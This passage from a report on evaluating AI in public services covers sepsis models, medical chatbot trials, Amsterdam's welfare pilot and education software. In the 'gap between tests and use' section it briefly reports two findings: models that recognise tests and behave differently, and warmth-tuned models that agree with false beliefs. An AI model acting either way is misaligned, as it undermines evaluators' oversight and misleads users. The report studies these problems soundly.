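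Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided that problem by using scores that three Boston-area hospitals had hidden from staff. They tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays. The usual analysis takes only the highest score from each stay or, if the patient developed sepsis, from the eight hours before it began. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

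The usual method overstates the model's accuracy because it ignores false alarms raised earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which left little time for false alarms. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, although it depends on the time window. A similar analysis by Wong and colleagues gave 0.75 to 0.85 at their four sites. In the Boston hospitals, the model also flagged about a third of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, compared with 9% of those aged 34 to 69.

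The second version is clearly better at predicting sepsis, but neither study measured whether using it saves lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic, while more than 100 health organisations still had the original.

### The gap between tests and use

Tests done before launch don't reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". One reason is that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named after. A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that wouldn't help with a real case.

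Two models with similar scores can also behave differently. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models trained to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs, yet their benchmark scores barely changed. A benefit office that asked its vendor for a friendlier chatbot would have to test the new version rather than rely on tests of the original.

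No test covers every situation, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Bengio's team worry about this mainly because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. It also gives public bodies a reason to build tests from realistic cases, with the clutter and missing details found in real ones. More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem, since a model that is better at the job may also be better at recognising a test.

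RISED tries to make offline tests stricter by replacing a single accuracy figure with five checks, each with default pass marks:

| Check | Main measure | Default pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Decisions that change when the same facts are recorded differently | Under 5% |
| Inclusivity | Gap in AUROC between the best- and worst-served groups | At most 0.05 |
| Sensitivity (to the threshold) | Decisions that change when the threshold moves | At most 10% |
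| Equity | Correlation between scores and an independent measure of need | At least 0.70, but a miss only prompts further investigation |
| Deployability | Time to process a batch of cases | At most half a second |

For the first three checks, a system passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of the mark. If the interval includes the mark, the verdict is "inconclusive". Like the limit suggested earlier for wrongful refusals, this rule stops a vendor from hiding a gap between groups by testing too few people.

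Bellibatlu and colleagues trained ten models, seven on health datasets (one of them synthetic) and three on credit and income datasets. None passed the inclusivity check; five failed and five had inconclusive results. On records of about 99,000 hospital stays by people with diabetes, recording the facts differently changed almost none of the model's decisions, but its AUROC differed by 0.26 between groups. A model predicting income had a respectable AUROC of 0.89, yet it gave one racial group favourable predictions at 12% of the rate of the most favoured group. Heart disease became harder to predict after a health survey dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol. An agency that redesigns its forms could have the same problem.

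Some of the failures reflect the pass marks as much as the models. Nine of the ten models failed the threshold check, which moves the threshold from 10% to 90%. In the synthetic dataset, moving the threshold by five points changed about 2% of decisions, while lowering it from 50% to 10% changed 20%. An agency would lower it that far only if it had radically revised its view of the harms, so it should test the range its officials might choose. Small groups can also exaggerate a gap. In one survey, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test reduced the AUROC gap from 0.33 to 0.22, which was still far above the limit.

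Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the pass marks as starting points that users should adjust, and have not yet calibrated them against systems in use. They treat a pass as evidence that a model may be ready to run on live cases with its output hidden from staff, not as permission to launch.

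## Testing with real users before the service depends on it

An offline test leaves out the people who type the questions and act on the answers. A public body can involve them gradually, using three kinds of test that cost far less than a full trial.

| Step | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled test | Typical users work through set cases, some with the system and some without | Whether people reach better decisions with it | Real stakes, and whatever follows the decision |
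| Silent running | The system processes live cases, but nobody deciding them sees its output | Whether it copes with current data, and how many cases it would flag | How staff respond to the output |
| Supervised pilot | A few sites use the output in real decisions, with extra checks | Whether it fits into the working day, and which failures are common | Rare harms and, without a comparison group, the field effect |

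### A medical chatbot and its users

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a controlled test of medical chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home. For most of the control group, that meant a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

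Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right response about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, that ratio implies nearly half of the control group did.

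In 100 typical cases, the models working alone would have named a relevant condition in about 95. The transcripts show that when people asked the questions, the models named one in about 69, and the people included one in their own answers in fewer than 35. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Some of the loss before that point came from incomplete descriptions. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. Two other people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain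 the difference that the researchers present as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started.

Users also had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

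Scores on exam questions did not predict these problems. The team tested the models on 236 medical exam benchmark questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it does not test how well a user describes the situation or chooses among the model's suggestions.

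Simulated users, language models told to play a person, did not predict the problems either. In 300 conversations, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. They were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher for choosing a response, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions there was no relationship between the two sets of scores. A model playing a patient probably describes symptoms in a more orderly way than most people would, and it can't easily answer as if it lacked the medical knowledge from its training.

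Simulated users are still a cheap way to find crashes and obviously dangerous answers. Before relying on them for more, an agency should compare them with real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) provides 909 conversations between people and language models for this purpose, but they cover maths tutoring and writing, so an agency would need to collect its own conversations about benefits or health.

The Oxford participants weren't ill, which limits what the test can show. Someone in real pain knows where it hurts without rereading a paragraph and has more reason to keep asking questions, but may be too frightened to describe the pain clearly. The gap between model and user could therefore be smaller or larger in real life.

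### Have newer models closed the gap?

All three models are now out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version, built on Gemini 2.0 Flash with little extra instruction, let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average.

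That suggests developers can recover much of the information users leave out by having the chatbot interview them. Doctors who read the same transcripts were less accurate than the chatbot, so its medical knowledge wasn't the weak point. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of up to five diagnoses and did not measure what users concluded from it, which is the stage where most of the loss happened in the Oxford test. The accuracy figures come only from people who later reported a diagnosis from a health professional, about 9% of the total.

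Newer models still don't reliably ask patients for missing information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on advising patients how urgently they need care. With suitable instructions, the models were right 66.9% of the time when the patient had given enough information and 33.5% of the time when they hadn't. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.5, found that the same model often questioned a patient thoroughly in one case and acted too soon in another. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests start after someone has already turned a patient's worries into a clear medical question. Doctors do much of their work before that point. In a 1975 study the paper cites, the referral letter and the patient's own account were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

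Many recent studies don't include real patients. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) used simulated conversations partly because real ones were hard to get, and *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used a language model as the patient in its automated conversations. So although current models can probably get more of the facts out of people than GPT-4o did, at least when developers tell them to, we don't know whether people then make better decisions. An agency could find out for its own chatbot at modest cost. Bean's team paid participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in all, and collected the data in under eight weeks.

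The same kind of test works for systems that advise staff. Officials could each decide 40 old claims, half with the benefits score and half without, and experts could check the decisions. Some of the claims should be ones the score gets wrong, because a test with only good advice could reveal improved accuracy but not false reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among physicians.

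### Silent running on live cases

Silent running tests the system on new cases as they arrive instead of a set prepared in advance. The benefits score would rank each new claim, and officials would decide the claim without seeing the rank. An advice chatbot could draft answers to real enquiries while phone staff answered them as usual. Evaluators then compare the hidden output with what happened.

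Testing a model on real cases without acting on its predictions can expose a failure before it affects anyone. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built a model to predict which babies with swollen kidneys had an obstruction. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's AUROC was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, when they first ran it silently on new patients. They found that the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further groups.

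Hiding the output also keeps it from biasing the results, as it did for the sepsis scores in the Boston hospitals. If officials don't know which claims the score has flagged, they can't search those claims harder for problems.

Silent running can also show whether an office could handle the workload. If the benefits score flags 120 claims a day and investigators can deal with 60, the agency needs a higher threshold or more investigators, and it is better to learn that while the flags are still hidden. Evaluators should log how often the data feed breaks, how many records arrive incomplete and how long each score takes.

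Hiding the system's output from staff creates an ethical problem if the output points to a serious danger they have missed. The agency should decide beforehand who will look at such cases and when that person must step in, even though stepping in slightly contaminates the test. A weekly review by someone outside the deciding team would probably be enough for most benefit claims, but it would clearly be too slow for a chatbot that handles suspected strokes.

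### Eye screening in Thailand

A system can pass a silent test and still fail when staff have to use it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Emma Beede and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that Google introduced in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. It looked for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In earlier tests on stored images, it had detected the disease about as accurately as specialists. Nurses in the clinics already photographed patients' eyes and sent the images away to be read, which could take ten weeks. The system was meant to give a result in about ten minutes.

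The system's developers had designed it to reject images too poor to judge, which was a sensible precaution. But only two of the clinics had a dedicated room they could darken, and photographs taken in brighter rooms were often poor. In the first six months the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. The study's rules said that a patient with a rejected image should see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. For some patients this meant a long journey and time off work, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part. Slow internet connections also made queues longer. When the connection at one clinic failed for two hours, the clinic screened only 100 of the 200 patients it had expected to screen that day.

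Running the system silently, with its results hidden, would have revealed the rejected images and slow uploads, but it wouldn't have shown nurses steering patients away from the study, because no patient would have had to travel because of a result.

Later field studies were more encouraging. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) followed 7,940 patients at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, with similar rates of false alarms. The model was evidently good enough for the clinics once staff had worked out how to use it. The study had no comparison group screened without AI, so it doesn't show whether the system saved anyone's sight.

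In a randomised trial in Rwanda, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) tested whether faster advice made patients more likely to see a specialist. They studied 275 people whom an AI system had marked for referral. Some got the advice immediately, while others waited several days for a human reading. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to the specialist, compared with 39.6% of the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Almost half the patients told immediately didn't go, so distance and cost still mattered.

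### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam took many more precautions with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the applications it investigated. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indicate ethnicity. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, and hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the project.

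According to *Researchworthiness*, an official public listing in the Algorithm Register, staff also received training and written instructions to discourage them from trusting the score too much. An enforcement officer checked each flag before an investigation began, and a different employee made the final decision.

A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop some variables but still wanted the project stopped. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. That objection doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, and a pilot could not have resolved it.

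Before the model went live, the city ran it on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to silent running, and it showed that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants' claims had deserved investigation and more to those in which they hadn't. The gap nearly disappeared. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

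In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the retrained model. The bias had reversed, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations than before, but the share that found a problem barely changed.

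The city probably caused the extra investigations by setting the threshold too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 45 of 800 men and 55 of 800 women. That is a 22% difference, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. If the model wrongly flagged many more people than that, chance is a less likely explanation.

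The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article, however, says a human reviewed the same applications. If caseworkers had kept screening a random half of the applications, the city could have compared the two methods directly.

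Whether the model looked biased also depended on the measure. The original model wrongly flagged 17.68% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% of Dutch ones, which looks unfair to the non-Dutch. But of the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.33% of the non-Dutch and 39.60% of the Dutch, which looks unfair to the Dutch. When groups differ in how often they make errors, a model generally can't be fair by every such measure at once. The city chose to equalise the share of each group wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation burdens the person investigated. That was a reasonable choice, and the city made it before the pilot. But its bias analysis hadn't considered parents, and Lighthouse found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them.

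In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months of testing. When the pilot stopped, the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

Stopping was defensible because the pilot had shown no clear benefit to weigh against a possible harm. But no study of 1,600 applications could have given the city the certainty it wanted. The city also returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased, and by mid-2025 it had repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. It would have been more useful to test whether the model's gaps between groups were smaller than the caseworkers'.

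### Designing a pilot that can fail

Pilots are common, but agencies can't learn much from many of them. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 41% of US federal agencies were running small AI pilots and only 8% were seeing results from mature programmes. They also describe a leading law firm that piloted an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring the benefits.

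Many pilots start with staff who volunteer, and volunteers tend to be more enthusiastic and better with computers than their colleagues. Pilot sites also get more help. For example, the clinicians who used AI Consult made clearly fewer treatment errors only after the clinics began coaching them. An agency can choose pilot sites at random from all those able to take part and record how many hours of support each receives. It can then cut support to the level it could provide everywhere and see whether people keep using the system.

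A short pilot may miss the busiest month of the year, and it ends before staff grow used to the system and check it less carefully. It will also miss rare harms. If nobody among 300 people suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 people in a service with a million users.

Measuring user satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring outcomes. In the Oxford test, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, even though they had done no better at choosing a response and worse at naming a condition. A pilot of an advice chatbot should therefore ask people what they plan to do next and have an expert check a sample of those plans. It should also include a comparison group that doesn't use the chatbot. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit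 preparation* (2026), all three groups used an AI tool in the Google Health app, and only its instructions differed. This design can show which version is best, but not whether any version is better than making a list on paper.

The agency should also decide before the pilot what result would end it. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 2% of claims without the benefits score, and independent reviewers will recheck 500 decisions made with it. If the score doesn't change that rate, the reviewers should find about 10 wrongful refusals. Chance alone would produce 12 or more about 30% of the time, so 12 is too low a threshold for ending the pilot. A threshold of 18 would cause a false alarm only about 1% of the time, but it would miss a doubling of the wrongful refusal rate about 30% of the time. Rechecking more decisions would let the agency reduce both kinds of error.

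Some events should stop a pilot the first time they happen, such as a chatbot telling someone with clear signs of a stroke to wait until morning. The agency needs to name a person who can switch the system off the same day, preferably someone whose career doesn't depend on the project. It should also write down what result would justify going ahead. Otherwise, a disappointing pilot can lead to more pilots while the sites keep using the system.

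## What two decades of education software trials found

By the early 2000s, American schools were buying a lot of teaching software, and the better-known products came with supporting studies and awards. The No Child Left Behind Act, then the main US school law, required a national study with control groups to test whether such software raised pupils' test scores.

### The study Congress ordered

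The products tested in *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) were chosen partly for their evidence of effectiveness. Developers submitted 160 products, and a team rated them on that evidence, their ability to run in many schools and the company's capacity to train teachers. After two outside panels had reviewed the candidates, the Education Department picked 16. All had at least some earlier evidence in their favour, and 12 had won or been nominated for awards. The department knew that choosing products this way could tilt the study towards good results, but it didn't want to spend money testing products with no evidence behind them.

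The researchers recruited 439 volunteer teachers from 132 schools in 33 districts, mostly in poorer areas. Within each school, they randomly chose which teachers could use the product. The others taught as usual, with whatever other software they already had. Vendors provided training and technical help, as they would for any customer, and teachers could use the product as little as they liked. The main analysis covered 9,424 pupils who took tests in autumn 2004 and again the next spring.

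| Products | Average score with the product | Average score without it | Average licence fee per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade reading | 50.2 | 49.5 | $100 |
| Fourth-grade reading | 42.1 | 41.7 | $96 |
| Sixth-grade maths | 52.2 | 50.8 | $18 |
| Algebra | 37.3% | 38.1% | $15 |

(The first three rows use a scale from 1 to 99 on which the national average is 50. The algebra row gives the percentage of correct answers.)

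None of the four differences was statistically significant. But the software did lead pupils to spend more time practising on their own, and teachers to lecture less and help individuals more. About nine in ten teachers said they would use the products again. An evaluator who measured only classroom practice and teacher satisfaction would have judged the software a success.

The first report averaged results across products, which is of little use to a school choosing between them. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues, 2009) added a second year of data and gave separate results for ten products. Only LeapTrack, a fourth-grade reading product, had a significant benefit. It raised scores by 1.97 points on the 99-point scale, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

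Even that result could be due to luck, since ten useless products would have had about a 22% chance of producing at least one significant benefit. The estimate for a first-grade product called Destination Reading was nearly the same, at 1.91 points, but it wasn't significant because its interval was wider (−1.56 to 5.38, compared with 0.48 to 3.46 for LeapTrack). So the study doesn't show that LeapTrack was the better product, or that the other nine were useless.

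### What the null result meant

Software companies objected that schools had hardly used the products. Pupils used them for only about 10% of lesson time in the subject, and Margaret Honey, a researcher who had advised on the study's design, said she was baffled that anyone expected a large effect from so little use. Mark Dynarski, who led the study, replied that teachers had received training and support, and that the 10% reflected their professional judgement (Trotter, 2007, *Major Study on Software Stirs Debate*). The study's data don't settle the dispute. In the first year, fourth-grade reading products seemed to work better where teachers used them more, but those teachers may have had other advantages, and no such pattern appeared in maths.

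The companies also complained, with some justification, that averaging across products had hidden the better ones. But according to Dynarski's report, developers had joined on the understanding that the study would publish only group results.

Another objection was that the study had tested the wrong kind of technology. A joint statement from education-technology groups, quoted in THE Journal's *DOE Software Study* (2007), said the study "was not designed" to assess every use of technology in schools. This is true, and the quoted words come from the study's own report. But districts were buying the specific products it tested.

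After the second report, Christopher Dede of Harvard said it contained nothing that would give superintendents a strong basis for decisions. Dynarski thought it could help some of them. He said the results needn't deter a district that already had the computers and wanted one of the products, while a sceptical district with little money could take them as support for its doubts. Responding to the suspicion that the study had missed real gains, he told Viadero (2009), in *Reading, Math Software Found to Have Little Effect on Scores*, "I'm not sure that the right answer isn't zero."

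Government Executive's *Missing the Mark* (2007) reported that Congress had already cut its main school technology programme from $700 million a year to $272 million, and that industry analysts feared districts would now buy less software.

Dynarski has the stronger argument about usage, at least from a buyer's point of view. When a district buys software, ordinary teachers use it with ordinary support, which is how the study tested it. The critics may well be right that students could learn more from some of the products under better conditions, but someone would have to pay for those conditions and show that they worked.

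### A gain in the second year

One of the ten products was Carnegie Learning's Cognitive Tutor Algebra I. Its estimated effect in the 2009 report was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance. A larger trial later tested the same product.

Cognitive Tutor is a whole algebra course in which pupils typically work with the software at their own pace two days a week and have ordinary lessons on the other three. John Pane and colleagues at the research organisation RAND recruited 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states, matched similar schools and randomly assigned them to adopt the course or keep their existing one. Each school took part for two years, with a different set of pupils each year. The researchers gave the schools "no special support", Pane told Education Week (2013), so that other schools could expect similar results.

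The Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* found that the course made no significant difference in the first year. In the second year, students in high schools using it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher than those in other high schools. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

Computer logs from 18 of the high schools don't support the obvious explanation that teachers had learned to use the software properly. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) found in *Mastery Learning in Practice* that the typical pupil spent 33 hours on the software in the first year and only 24 in the second. The software is supposed to keep pupils on a topic until they have mastered it, but they moved on early more often in the second year. When teachers moved pupils on early, it probably lowered the pupils' scores.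 Perhaps the teachers got better at teaching the three days of ordinary lessons, or at choosing which topics mattered. Some of the difference between the years may also be luck.

A district would have dropped Cognitive Tutor after a one-year trial but bought it on the second year's results alone. The federal study also followed 115 teachers into a second year. Algebra products did better with experienced teachers, reading products did about the same, and sixth-grade maths products did significantly worse. It seems reasonable to give a complicated product two years, but vendors shouldn't be able to ask for another year whenever the first one disappoints. The plan should therefore state the length of the trial and which year counts before anyone sees a result.

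### Homework in Maine

ASSISTments, a free tool from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, changes school life much less. Pupils type in their answers to maths homework and immediately learn whether they are right, sometimes with a hint. A chart shows the teacher which problems the class found hard and which wrong answers were common, so the next lesson can focus on those. Schools keep their textbooks and decide how much homework to set.

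Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, tested it in Maine, where the state gives every seventh-grader a laptop. They randomly assigned schools to use ASSISTments, with training for teachers, or to carry on with their usual homework. Their analysis covered 2,850 pupils in 43 schools. A second team ran a larger trial in North Carolina. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024) gives the main results of both. (Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, helped pay for the second trial.)

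| Trial | Pupils | What they took | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early experiment over four days | 28 | A test the experimenter had developed | 0.6 SD |
| Maine, one school year | 2,850 | A standardised test at the end of the year | 0.18 SD |
| North Carolina, one school year | 9,073 | The state test, a year after the programme ended | 0.10 SD |

The effect gets smaller down the table because a short test on exactly what pupils have just practised will show a bigger gain than a broad test months later, not because the tool got worse. The North Carolina figure is arguably the most impressive of the three, because the benefit was still there after a year without the tool. The team had also planned to test pupils at the end of the programme, but that exam was cancelled because of the pandemic. American seventh-graders typically gain about 0.30 SD in maths over a year, so Maine's 0.18 equals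 more than half a year's progress, at a cost of less than $100 a pupil. But a buyer who had budgeted based on the 28-pupil experiment would have expected more than three times that benefit.

The two large trials of ASSISTments differed on which pupils gained most. In Maine, pupils with below-average scores gained 0.29 SD, significantly more than other pupils. In North Carolina, there were signs that stronger pupils gained more. A school that adopted ASSISTments to close a gap because of the Maine result might have widened it slightly. Findings about subgroups need replication at least as much as findings about averages.

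### Delhi and rural Peru

Mindspark, a program from the Indian company Educational Initiatives, tests each pupil and then sets work at the level they have actually reached. In *Disrupting Education?*, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) found that the average sixth-grader in their Delhi study was about two and a half grades behind in maths, and the average ninth-grader about four and a half. They held a lottery among 619 pupils for free places at after-school centres, which offered 45 minutes on the software and 45 minutes with a teaching assistant, six days a week.

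After four and a half months, pupils who had won a place scored 0.37 SD higher in maths and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than those who hadn't, even though winners attended only a little over half the sessions. These are large effects, but pupils who lost the lottery got no extra lessons, so the trial measured the combined effect of the software, a teaching assistant and several more hours of study a week. The researchers argue that the software caused most of the gain, because another trial in Delhi found that after-school group tutoring without it had no effect. This is decent evidence, though weaker than a comparison with a third group in the same lottery, tutored without the software, would have been.

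Mindspark pupils' maths marks in their own schools' exams barely changed. Those exams covered the official syllabus for their grade, and a ninth-grader who has progressed from fifth-grade to sixth-grade maths still can't answer ninth-grade questions. An evaluator who took the cheapest option and used only the marks that schools already collect would have missed a large improvement.

Peru's government bought hundreds of thousands of small, cheap laptops for pupils through the One Laptop per Child project, and randomly chose which of a set of poor rural primary schools would get them first. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied about 320 of the schools. After 15 months, the schools with laptops had more than one computer per pupil, while the others had about one for every eight pupils. The researchers found no improvement in maths or language.

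*Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025) tested the common reply to such results, that new technology needs time, by following 531 schools through ten years of official records. It found no significant effect on school results, finishing secondary school or going to university, and some signs that pupils in schools with laptops moved up through the grades more slowly. Pupils did become better at using computers. Their teachers had received a little training but made limited use of the laptops in lessons.

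### What separated the successes from the failures

The clearest difference in results is between programs that only supply equipment and those that also give pupils something to do with it. Maine is a good test because pupils in both groups had laptops. Roschelle's team say there is limited evidence that the state's laptop policy, in place since 2001, had improved maths on its own, but adding a homework tool and showing teachers how to use it did improve maths. Research reviews cited in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) also found that more computers and better internet access haven't consistently raised achievement, whereas programs that give pupils targeted practice and quick feedback have a better record, especially in maths.

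Yet most of the products in the federal study also offered practice and feedback, and at least 94% of their teachers attended the training. So those features may be necessary, but they aren't enough.

Effective software doesn't have to adapt the work to each pupil, either. Adaptation was central to Mindspark, but ASSISTments pupils mostly did the same homework as the rest of their class. The Hechinger Report's *The value of one-size-fits-all math homework* describes teachers projecting the class's results, without names, and going over the problems that many pupils got wrong. The software may have helped mainly by showing teachers what to teach next.

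People did much of the teaching in all the successful programmes. With Cognitive Tutor, the teacher led class three days a week, and Mindspark's centres had assistants. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial (RCT) of Saga Technology* reports that a programme combining tutoring with an education technology platform for one class period a day raised ninth-graders' maths scores by 0.19 SD. The Peruvian programme relied on the laptops to change what teachers did, but teaching mostly stayed the same.

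A list like this is easy to compile once the results are in. In 2004, the vendor of almost any of the 16 products could have claimed that it gave quick feedback, fitted the syllabus and supported the teacher. The list can help a buyer choose which products to try, and it's a good reason to be wary of anyone selling equipment alone, but it can't replace a trial.

### When practice improves and learning doesn't

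Generative AI, which produces new text on request, can do the pupil's work, a problem that earlier software mostly avoided. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) showed the danger in four 90-minute maths sessions with about 1,000 high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints written by teachers and held back the answers, and some with only their books and notes.

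Pupils who practised with the plain chatbot scored 48% better during practice than those without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127% better in practice and about the same as the group without AI in the exam. If the researchers had measured only practice, both tools would have looked successful, and schools might have adopted the one that lowered exam scores.

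Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a new topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed some students, chosen at random, to use AI and forbade it for the rest. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 SD higher. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead.

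How students used the chatbot may explain the difference. Of those who used it, 61% mainly asked for help such as explanations, and 9% mainly had it do the work. The second group handed in better essays at first, but had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without AI. Students chose how to use the chatbot, though, so those who let it write may already have differed from the others.

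Time may matter just as much. Everyone in that experiment had about half an hour and nothing to gain by finishing early. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui (2025), undergraduates preparing a presentation could stop when they liked. Those with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for the others, and did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Homework is more like the Brazilian trial, because pupils who can finish quickly probably will.

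AI also makes learning harder to measure. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) excluded ten classes' terms from its analysis of learning because nobody could verify that students had taken the assessments without AI. Unplanned exclusions like this are normally a bad sign in a trial, but keeping the unverified results would have been worse. An evaluation of a maths tutor should now use a supervised exam and specify this in its plan from the start.

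### Tutors in Britain and Sierra Leone

Two trials involving Google tested AI tutors in ordinary schools, with quite different roles for the adults.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports the British trial, which studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five secondary schools. When pupils got a question wrong, the platform gave some a written hint and connected others to an online chat. In about half of the chats, chosen at random, a human tutor wrote the messages. In the rest, LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted the messages, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before sending it.

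Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged or with a tiny edit, such as deleting an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. After chatting with a tutor, 93.0% of pupils with LearnLM and 91.2% of those with a human alone corrected their mistake, compared with 65.4% of those who got a hint. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% of the LearnLM group answered correctly, compared with 60.7% of the human-only group and 56.2% of the hint group.

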